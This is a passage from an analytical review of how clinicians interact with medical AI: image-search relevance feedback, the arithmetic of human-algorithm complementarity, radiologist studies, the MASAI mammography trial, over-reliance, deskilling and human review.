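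Physicians won't all draw the same outline, so the researchers also made the outlines 50% larger or smaller. Classification accuracy changed by less than 3%. This suggests that hasty drawing does little harm, but the test doesn't cover cases where two radiologists disagree about which part of the lung is diseased.

The Purdue team later ran a trial in which 11 physicians diagnosed images with and without ASSERT. Purdue University's *Content-Based Image Retrieval from large Medical Image Databases* reports that the system doubled their accuracy.

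Physicians also influenced the features. Kak and Pavlopoulou (2000), in *Computer Vision Techniques for Content-Based Image Retrieval from Large Medical Databases*, describe a second set of features based on the patterns that doctors look for in lung scans. For honeycombing, a pattern of clustered holes, the software reduces the region to a skeleton of thin lines and counts the cells between them. For small nodules, it measures roundness. Kak and Pavlopoulou believed that experts could say what they look for in lung CT. The approach depends on this, so it doesn't work for the "instinctive" knowledge that interested Holzinger.

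### Relevance feedback

Radiologists can judge that two images are similar even when they can't explain why. In relevance feedback, the user marks search results as relevant or not relevant, and the software changes the search accordingly. ASSERT had a crude version of this. If the physician accepted fewer than two of the four images, it searched the whole archive in case its prediction of the disease was wrong.

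The method comes from text search, where J. J. Rocchio devised the classic formula. It treats each image as a list of features and moves the query towards the relevant results and away from the others:

$$q' = \alpha q + \frac{\beta}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} x - \frac{\gamma}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

Here $q$ is the old query and $q'$ is the new one. $R$ is the set of images marked relevant, $N$ is the set marked not relevant, and $|R|$ and $|N|$ are their sizes. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the original query, the relevant images and the irrelevant images affect $q'$.

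Suppose the software describes a patch of lung by its darkness and its coarseness, each from 0 to 10, and the query is (6, 5). The radiologist marks the images at (7, 3) and (9, 7) as relevant and the one at (4, 1) as not relevant. The relevant images average (8, 5). With weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, the new query is

$$0.5\,(6,5) + 0.75\,(8,5) - 0.25\,(4,1) = (8,6)$$

Moving the query changes the order of images the radiologist hasn't seen yet. An image at (2, 2) was 5.0 units from the old query and an image at (10, 9) was 5.7 units away, so the first ranked higher. From the new query the distances are 7.2 and 3.6, so the second now ranks higher.

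Rocchio's formula works badly when relevant images come in two distinct forms, because it averages them. If a disease makes some lungs very dark and others very pale, the average is a medium grey that might match neither.

The software can also change how it measures distance. Rui and colleagues proposed this for image search in 1998, in a method that gives more weight to features on which the relevant images agree. A simple version is

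$$d(x,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - q_i)^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$ among the relevant images. In the example, the two relevant images differ by 2 in darkness and by 4 in coarseness, so darkness gets twice the weight. This is very close to what Holzinger meant by an expert influencing the distance measure step by step. But two images can easily agree on a feature by coincidence, and users tend not to mark many. The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study chose about two examples per search on average.

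Banerjee, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Relevance Feedback for Enhancing Content Based Image Retrieval*, tested feedback on 811 X-rays showing 69 types of bone tumour. Their system combined pixel measurements with the kind of descriptive terms radiologists use. It estimated the query's terms from the user's feedback, so a trainee who didn't know the right terms could still search with them. The estimates were more than 80% accurate for most terms.

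The search results were scored by mean average precision. For each relevant image in a query's ranked list, precision is the share of images up to and including that one that are relevant. The query's score is the average of those shares. If a query has two relevant images, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. The mean over all queries started at 0.20 and rose to about 0.90 after four rounds of feedback from either of two specialist radiologists.

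That is a very large gain, but such scores can rise partly because images the user has already approved move to the top of the list. The archive held only about 12 images per tumour type, so a radiologist could mark a good share of the relevant ones within four rounds. A stricter test would score only images the user hadn't marked. The scores also measure how well the software found what the radiologists wanted, not whether the search improved their diagnoses.

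The software can also choose what to ask, as in active learning. *Content based medical image retrieval* (2017), a thesis on liver CT scans, describes a system that asks the radiologist for the most informative descriptive term in each round. The system then uses the connections between terms to update its estimates of the other terms. A few answers improved the search considerably.

Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. The search engine Khresmoi accepted text and image queries and let users mark results as relevant or not. In a test, 11 participants, nearly all of them in radiology, found at least one relevant image in 27 of 31 searches (87%). AuntMinnieEurope's *Specialist imaging search tool shows promise* (2015) contrasts this with a success rate of about 75% for existing tools in an earlier study. With only 31 searches, Khresmoi's true success rate could plausibly be between 71%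 and 95%. The test also included no comparison with a version of Khresmoi without feedback.

Relevance feedback doesn't fit neatly into either the training loop or the decision loop. The radiologist's marks change what the software shows next, so the search is interactive. But in Cai and colleagues' tool, for example, the marks don't change the underlying neural network and affect only the current search. A system would have to store the marks and retrain on them for one radiologist's judgement to affect the next user's results.

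### The source for Holzinger's claim

Holzinger mentions image search in the same sentence where he claims that people sometimes outperform algorithms at reading medical images. The sentence ends with a single citation, to a 2011 review of content-based image retrieval in radiology.

That review surveys search methods and discusses which ones radiology could adopt from other fields. It reasonably supports the idea that a radiologist's feedback could improve a search, but its purpose isn't to compare radiologists with algorithms. It cites a 2005 study that compared them at finding lung nodules, but Holzinger doesn't cite that study. The experiments on half-second impressions of mammograms are much closer to his claim, although most of them compared radiologists with chance.

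The mistake only slightly weakens the case for relevance feedback. A radiologist can improve a search even if an algorithm is better at diagnosis, because the radiologist knows what the search is for. So a search system's success isn't evidence that radiologists see things that algorithms miss.

### Tests with clinicians

Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether guiding a search helps the clinician. Their tool, SMILY, uses a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that is similar for similar-looking images. Pathologists can guide the search in three ways, including cropping the query to the part that matters and picking results they want more of. When they pick results, the average of those results' embeddings replaces the query's embedding, which is Rocchio's formula with $\beta = 1$ and the other weights at zero.

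The third way is a slider for a concept such as fused glands. To make one, pathologists label some images that show the concept and some that don't. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the two groups of embeddings, and the direction $V$ at right angles to this boundary represents "more fused glands". Moving the slider to +0.5 changes the query from $q$ to $q + 0.5V$. About 20 labels gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

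In a preliminary test, pathologists who didn't know which results came from a guided search rated from 1 to 7 how strongly the desired feature appeared. Sliders raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.4, and chosen examples raised it from 2.8 to 4.6. Examples worked less well partly because images contain more than one feature. One user kept choosing images that happened to contain a lot of connective tissue, so he kept getting more of it until he switched to a slider.

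Twelve pathologists then diagnosed six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search that listed the most similar images. They rated SMILY's results as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and said it took less effort (2.8 against 3.3). All twelve preferred it. But their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, and the study was too small to detect a modest difference. The researchers had also chosen the images because pathologists had disagreed on them, so the correct answers were debatable.

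The pathologists trusted SMILY more, even though the study found no evidence that it made them more accurate. That could be a problem if trust makes doctors check less carefully. But some pathologists used the tools to test the algorithm, for instance by changing one feature and seeing whether the results changed sensibly, which could help them learn when to distrust it.

Studies in radiology have mostly tested image search as a whole, with little or no guidance from the user. In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022) asked eight readers with varying experience to diagnose 80 chest CT scans. Each scan showed one of four interstitial lung diseases, which inflame or scar the tissue around the air sacs. The software measured the extent and distribution of six patterns in the lungs and retrieved the three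 most similar cases with their diagnoses.

Accuracy rose from 46.1% without the search to 60.9% with it, and every reader improved. Agreement between readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.32 to 0.47.

The readers always diagnosed the scans first without help, then again two weeks later with the search results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They could also have improved by adopting the most common diagnosis among the three retrieved cases, without comparing any images. If so, the search was working as an automatic classifier, and a predicted diagnosis alone might have helped as much.

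*Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) came closer to normal working conditions. Eight radiologists read scans at a hospital workstation and could use books or the internet. In the second phase they could also use a prototype from the company contextflow, which took part in the study. When a radiologist drew a box around a suspicious area, the software searched more than five billion image patches from 6,542 scans and found similar ones within a second. It also suggested possible diagnoses and linked to reference articles.

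The paper's abstract reports that "overall" accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2%, which was not statistically significant. But the detailed results show that these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up:

| Readings | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing looked up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| Something looked up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
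| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by more than five points in each group but by less than two points overall. This is probably because radiologists look things up when a case is hard, and the tool made this so easy that they also did it for moderately hard cases. Those cases moved from the first group, where they were among the hardest, to the second, where they were among the easiest. Such a move can raise average accuracy in both groups without changing any diagnosis. The overall accuracy in the last row is therefore the best guide to the tool's effect, and it shows almost no change.

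The same problem affects the study's main finding, that reading time fell by 31.3%. This estimate adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. The unadjusted average fell from 279 to 222 seconds, or about 20%. That would still be valuable, but the radiologists did the readings without the tool 9 to 15 months earlier, so added experience might explain some of the drop. Each radiologist read different scans in the two phases, so memory of the cases can't explain it.

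Spada and colleagues list further experiments from 2025. Rumberger and colleagues found that image search helped radiologists classify masses around the eye on MRI, and Park and colleagues found better accuracy and agreement among nine readers looking for one pattern of lung scarring. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested four readers on 28 cases and saw a learning effect, especially in trainees. Together with Choe and colleagues' result, these studies make it fairly likely that seeing similar cases can help with specific, difficult diagnoses. They provide much less evidence that the benefit comes from the radiologist guiding the search.

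### What the expert supplies now

ASSERT needed an outline for every search and relied on hand-designed features. Newer systems learn their features from the images, and *Content-Based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-Inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging* (2025) explains that this preserves details which hand-designed features often lost. With these systems, a radiologist may only need to draw a rough box or submit the whole scan.

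Experts still do much of the work, but more of it happens before anyone searches. Contextflow's prototype learned what "similar" means from scans that experts had labelled with 19 lung patterns. Other systems learn from the reports radiologists already write, by giving an image and its description similar embeddings. This avoids special labelling, but any gaps in the reports carry over to the system. Someone also has to confirm the diagnoses in the archive, ideally by biopsy or follow-up, because a convincing match with a wrong diagnosis could mislead the user. By the definition of interactive machine learning, this approach is less interactive, because experts provide most of these labels in advance.

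Learned features haven't closed the semantic gap. In *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (2025), Oosawa, Kurosaki and colleagues tested a Fujifilm system on 25 queries and examined the five nearest cases for each. Fujifilm reports that when the query showed interstitial lung disease, 94% of the retrieved cases matched on that label. When it didn't, only 64% matched, so about a third of those results showed interstitial lung disease that the patient didn't have.

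Image search has been slow to reach hospitals. Long, Antani and colleagues (2009), in *Content-based Image Retrieval in Medicine*, found widespread enthusiasm among engineers but concluded that practical medical use was "yet to be realized". Seventeen years later, Spada and colleagues write that no commercial system exists for clinical radiology. Companies such as contextflow and Fujifilm have developed systems, so that may be too strong, but routine use is clearly rare. Spada and colleagues blame the shortage of archives with confirmed diagnoses, the lack of standard measures of success, and unclear rules for approving software that returns similar cases instead of an answer.

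Similarity depends on the task. A radiologist identifying a lung tumour wants cases with the same shape and texture, while one checking whether treatment is working wants patients whose tumours changed in size in the same way, even if their current scans look quite different. Most systems reduce similarity to one distance between embeddings. According to Spada and colleagues, no existing system lets clinicians choose the kind of similarity as they search. SMILY's sliders did something like this for prostate tissue in 2019, so the idea is feasible, but radiology would need sliders for many more organs and diseases.

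Better embeddings can't fully replace this kind of guidance, because a radiologist may need different results for the same scan depending on the question. A short written request might guide the search as well as marking images does, and would take less time than the 86 seconds SMILY's users typically spent on each round of choosing examples.

Storing the feedback to improve later searches is riskier. Spada and colleagues see it as a way to teach systems which patients followed a similar course over time, since few datasets record this. But they warn that expert feedback is subjective, hard to collect at scale, and liable to build reviewers' biases into the model. A radiologist who overlooks an unusual form of a disease might mark cases of it as irrelevant, and a system retrained on these marks would show such cases less often to everyone else.

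## What happens when the expert and the algorithm decide together

Image search software leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Other software supplies its own answer, such as "suspicious" or a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the radiologist decides what to do with it. Even a radiologist who is less accurate than the software could improve on its answers, as long as the two make different mistakes. If the pair does better than either alone, researchers call this complementarity.

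### The arithmetic of complementarity

Suppose an algorithm and a radiologist each judge the same 100 scans as "cancer" or "no cancer". The algorithm gets 80 right, the radiologist gets 75 right, and both are wrong on 10.

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 65 | 10 |
| Radiologist wrong | 15 | 10 |

The expert and the algorithm are both right on 65 scans. They disagree on another 25, and one of them is right on each, so the pair can get at most 90 scans right by choosing between their answers. To beat the algorithm's 80, they have to choose correctly on more than 15 of the 25 disagreements, or over 60%. Tossing a coin to choose would give 77.5 on average, which is worse than using the algorithm alone.

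If the radiologist has the final say and overrules the algorithm correctly $r$ times and wrongly $w$ times, the pair scores

$$80 + r - w$$

The radiologist improves on the algorithm only if they are right more than half the times they overrule it. A radiologist who never defers to the algorithm overrules it 25 times and is right 10 times, which brings the score back to 75.

The radiologist therefore needs some way to tell those 10 scans from the other 15. Knowing that the algorithm is more accurate overall doesn't help, because that is only a reason to follow it every time. The radiologist's confidence might help. Suppose they feel sure of their answer on 8 of the 10 scans where they are right and on 3 of the 15 where they are wrong. If they overrule the algorithm only when sure, the pair scores 80 + 8 − 3 = 85. But if they feel sure on half of each group, the same policy scores 77.5. The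 radiologist could also use the algorithm's stated confidence, experience of the scans it tends to get wrong, or facts it never received, as in Meehl's broken leg example.

Complementarity gets harder to achieve as the algorithm improves. If the algorithm gets 90 of 100 scans right, the radiologist still gets 75, and both fail on 5, they again disagree on 25. But the radiologist is now right on only 5 of those, so the pair has to settle more than 80% of the disagreements correctly to beat the algorithm alone.

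### Experiments across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the algorithm's output. The researchers put the results on a common scale with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

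$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of the pair} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The pairs had a $g$ of 0.64 compared with people alone, but −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the algorithm. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the pairs would score 6.4 points above unaided people but 2.3 points below the better of the two. A study that only compares doctors with and without an algorithm will therefore often find that the algorithm helps, without showing that it would have done better alone.

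The result depended heavily on whether the people or the algorithm performed better alone. Pairs scored 0.46 above the people alone when the people were better, and 0.54 below the algorithm alone when the algorithm was better. The arithmetic above doesn't explain this difference, since the pair needs to settle the same share of disagreements in either case. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

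One experiment used the same design for two tasks, classifying bird images and spotting fake hotel reviews, and the algorithm was 73% accurate on both. People working alone were 81% accurate on the birds and 90% accurate with the algorithm's help. On the reviews they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to copy the algorithm.

If people's mistakes were unrelated to the algorithm's and people always kept an answer that both had right, they settled about 86% of the disputed bird images correctly. For the disputed reviews, they settled about 60% correctly, but they needed 69% to beat the algorithm. This supports the suggestion, though it is only one experiment.

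The average loss may not apply to every kind of collaboration. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the algorithm. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, without practising or being told which answers were correct.

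Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave participants the correct answers. When people also saw explanations of the algorithm's output, the human-algorithm pairs had a $g$ of 0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. The estimate of 0.30 is uncertain (−0.18 to 0.48), and no study assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. This feedback would also be hard to provide in a hospital, where a biopsy result may arrive weeks later and many patients never have a biopsy.

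*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them missing from the earlier review. Pairs again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors are possible, but it would take many to turn a loss of that size into a gain.

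### How radiologists weighed an algorithm's predictions

Most of those experiments didn't involve experts making decisions in their own field. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, an algorithm's predicted probabilities, both or neither. The algorithm used only the X-ray. Accuracy here means agreement with the reference standard, which was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

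The algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. But seeing the algorithm's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it moved their answers about 18% closer to the algorithm's. Giving them the clinical history reduced their errors by 4%.

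To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. If $q$ is a radiologist's probability of disease before seeing the prediction and $p$ is the probability afterwards, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,E + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $E$ is the strength of the algorithm's evidence. Correct updating means that $b$ and $d$ are both 1 and that $E$ counts only what the algorithm adds to the radiologist's own reading. The researchers estimated $b$ at 0.26 and $d$ at 0.88.

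Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the algorithm's evidence should multiply those odds by 4. The correct answer is then 50%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say about 30%.

The radiologists gave the algorithm's prediction too little weight, but that alone would only have made it less helpful than it should have been. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although both were looking at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the chance at 50%. The algorithm's prediction is 30%. Because that is above 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and becomes more confident. But if the algorithm's prediction is usually higher than 30% when such a shadow really is disease, the radiologist should have become less confident.

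In 22.5% of assessments, treating the prediction as independent evidence pointed in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' answers got worse. More generally, predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out.

Individual results also varied around the average, and 48% of the radiologists improved. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the participants across 15 findings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the algorithm's help changed individual radiologists' average error by amounts ranging from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Their unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes could noticeably alter a radiologist's rank. After correcting for chance variation, the half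 who benefited most still improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI assistance. Unaided skill didn't predict it either when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, but someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without help.

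Agarwal and colleagues cite a newer study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the algorithm's help. This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when they are likely to be wrong has a reason to defer to the algorithm in those cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from practice, the MASAI trial, is more encouraging. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard process in most European programmes, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

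*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's earlier results. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. But they could still have found more harmless cancers while missing more dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

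*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the trial's final results, published in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. News reports called this a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was much worse on this measure, and found that it was not. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

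The raw counts in ecancer's report make the 80.5% look a little less impressive. Screening detected 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The groups were nearly the same size, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths nor the detection of such harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis.

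MASAI also doesn't demonstrate complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. It compares radiologists using AI with radiologists who work without it and spend more time in total. Hospitals that already employ two readers need that comparison, but it doesn't show whether the remaining reader improves on the software's results.

The radiologists in MASAI did find more cancers despite doing fewer readings, so the software must have helped them in a way that the chest X-ray algorithm did not, possibly because it marked a place on the image. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it is a tumour, but has nothing to check when given only a probability of 30%. The Swedish radiologists also had one narrow task and many months to get used to the tool. Even in breast screening, though, AI assistance doesn't always help. The meta-analysis *Deep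 Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found that it brought radiologists no significant improvement in reading tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A radiologist can over-rely on an algorithm by accepting its wrong answers, or under-rely on it by rejecting its right ones. Measures that reduce one of these errors often increase the other.

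In a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's suggested diagnosis and its reasons. Better-quality reasons cut by 21% the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion, but raised by 71% the odds of accepting a wrong one, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

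In one case, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour, but the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma. It supported this with a detailed description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection and explained its reasoning well. Three of the five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one. The readers could not easily tell from the quality of the argument whether the model was right.

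Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. General training in AI may offer less protection. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's errors still misled physicians who had received such training.

The study also suggests that experts help the model. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it received descriptions written by radiologists, while GPT-4o was right in 27% when it received the images. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with the improvement, but GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

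Experts can lose the benefit of a good algorithm by relying on it too little. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would have gained far more by copying its answers than they did by consulting it. Rejecting good advice may not explain the whole gap, however, because some physicians may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

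### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors who use an algorithm every day might also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

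All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. A plausible explanation comes from a separate study that Zhou cites, in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on, perhaps because they waited for it to point something out.

But the patients before and after differed in sex and in the use of sedation, and although the researchers adjusted for such differences, there may have been others they didn't record. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

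Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
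|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after using it than before. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the plausible change in the adjusted odds of finding a growth ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which is hard to reconcile with the 31% fall estimated in Poland.

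The Norwegian trial is better evidence because it was designed to follow each doctor through all three stages. But its measure excludes growths under 5 mm, and Sánchez reports much of the software's benefit among those small growths. Doctors could have become worse at finding them without any change in the Norwegian figures. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has established how common or lasting it is.

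If using the software makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without the software would overstate its benefit.

### Ways to divide the cases

Many of these failures arise because an expert sees every case alongside the algorithm's answer. Hospitals could instead let the algorithm handle some cases and send the rest to a person. In Norway, researchers applied commercial software to 30,724 past three-dimensional mammograms. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that radiologists could reduce their reading by about 70% if they read only the scans the software rated as high-risk, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

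MASAI was more cautious, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The Norwegian result was calculated from old records. Radiologists who received only high-risk scans might read them differently, for example by calling back more women because they expected to see more cancer.

Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment to work out which chest X-rays should go to the algorithm, which to a radiologist, and which to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's prediction. Even if missing a disease is an extremely serious error, their best policy for one common finding involves a radiologist in only 51% of cases. In most of those, the radiologist doesn't see the prediction. This policy would lead to fewer serious errors than having radiologists read everything unaided, and would save about half of the $10 that each reading costs. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more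 of them would see the prediction under the best policy, so the case for withholding it depends on mistakes that training might fix.

Passing only uncertain cases to a radiologist works if the algorithm is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. General-purpose chatbots are often confident when they are wrong, as The Decoder's report on RadLE 2.0 showed, and no radiologist would see those mistakes.

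A third option is for the expert and the algorithm to assess each case separately, with their answers compared afterwards. In a study at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, software checked 3,856 scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. Radiologists read the same scans without seeing the software's results while reading them. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the radiologists and the software agreed on more than 96% of the scans. The software identified 55 patients with aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported.

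The radiologists found 71.8% of the aneurysms and the software found 84.6%. But the radiologists were right 92.7% of the time when they reported one, compared with 78.2% for the software. These figures imply that the software missed about 30 aneurysms that the radiologists found. Rereading the roughly 140 scans on which they disagreed, but not the other 3,700, could therefore catch aneurysms that either one had missed. The figures also imply that the researchers counted only aneurysms that at least one side had found, so both detection rates are probably too high.

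When the expert and the algorithm judge each case separately, the algorithm can't influence the expert's first opinion, and a formula can combine their two answers. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent judgements statistically does produce complementarity, whereas results are mixed when people look at an algorithm's output and decide for themselves. Judging separately saves no time, because the expert still reads every case and someone has to settle the disagreements. It is better suited to detecting dangerous conditions that radiologists often miss than to screening programmes that are short of radiologists.

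### Whether to require a human reviewer

Many people want a human to approve every decision, however accurate the algorithm is, and in medicine there are good reasons for this. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the algorithm didn't have. Expert readers also resisted some of the language models' wrong suggestions. And an algorithm can fail in ways its developers didn't anticipate, when a person who sees each patient may be the last chance to stop a harmful treatment.

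Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis of MASAI, told ecancer that the results don't support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every scan. She is right, but MASAI also isn't evidence that the remaining radiologist was necessary, because the trial didn't test screening without one.

A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing to accuracy. In the worked example, $r$ and $w$ would both be zero and the pair would score 80, the same as the algorithm alone. The hospital would still pay for the reviewer's time, and patients might believe that someone had checked the result. Overruling the algorithm without good reason is worse. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the algorithm rated disease as very unlikely, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction.

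Reviewing is also especially hard when errors are rare. Suppose radiologists had to check the 70% of Norwegian mammograms that the software would have cleared. If screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, they would read around 21,500 scans to find about five cancers. Few people could stay alert through that, and the radiologists might save more lives doing other work.

Reviewing single cases does not reliably reveal that an algorithm has stopped working well. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using it when an outside evaluation measured its AUC at only 0.63. Doctors who saw its alerts one at a time had not detected the problem. Regular tests on many patients would guard against that kind of failure better than having a doctor sign off on each decision.

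For some narrow tasks, it is already realistic to do without the reviewer. Sánchez cites a trial in which software screened people with diabetes for eye damage and no specialist checked its results. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set for US approval.

A human reviewer is therefore easiest to justify where they can examine the patient or learn something the software doesn't know, and have enough time to use that information. A hospital could check whether its reviewers help by recording each time they overrule the software and following up the patient, which would give estimates of $r$ and $w$. The count would be somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because a patient whose cancer was wrongly dismissed will probably return with symptoms, while there may never be a test to prove that a radiologist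 was right to dismiss a false alarm.

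## Why an experiment with human experts cannot be rerun exactly

Counting how often a radiologist at one hospital correctly overrules an algorithm would show whether that radiologist helps there, but not whether a different radiologist would help or whether the same one would do as well next year. Interactive training makes the problem worse, because the expert's answers also determine what the algorithm learns. For this reason, Holzinger warned that such experiments may be impossible to replicate.

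### Holzinger's argument in steps

Holzinger gives his reasoning in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The result of an interactive experiment depends on the answers a person gives during it.
2. People are subjective and individual, so nobody can copy them the way they copy data or code.
3. Therefore nobody can run the same experiment twice.
4. Therefore nobody can replicate the result.

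The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. Researchers can't copy the patients in a drug trial either, but medicine relies on replications in which another hospital gives the same drug to different patients with the same disease and checks whether they improve by a similar amount on average.

The fourth step would follow if the claim were about a particular person, because testing "Dr Huber improves this algorithm" requires Dr Huber. But anyone who can recruit some chest radiologists can test "chest radiologists improve this algorithm". However, many interactive experiments draw conclusions about experts in general from only one or two experts. For example, a single lung specialist rated ASSERT's search results, so nobody knows how much those ratings reflect the system and how much they reflect the specialist.

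Holzinger suggests that automatic methods dominate partly because they are easier to evaluate and publish, and some of the studies described earlier fit this explanation. Lüth and colleagues used stored labels, and Awasthi and colleagues used a simulated user. Lüth's team could not have trained thousands of networks if a radiologist had had to answer every query.

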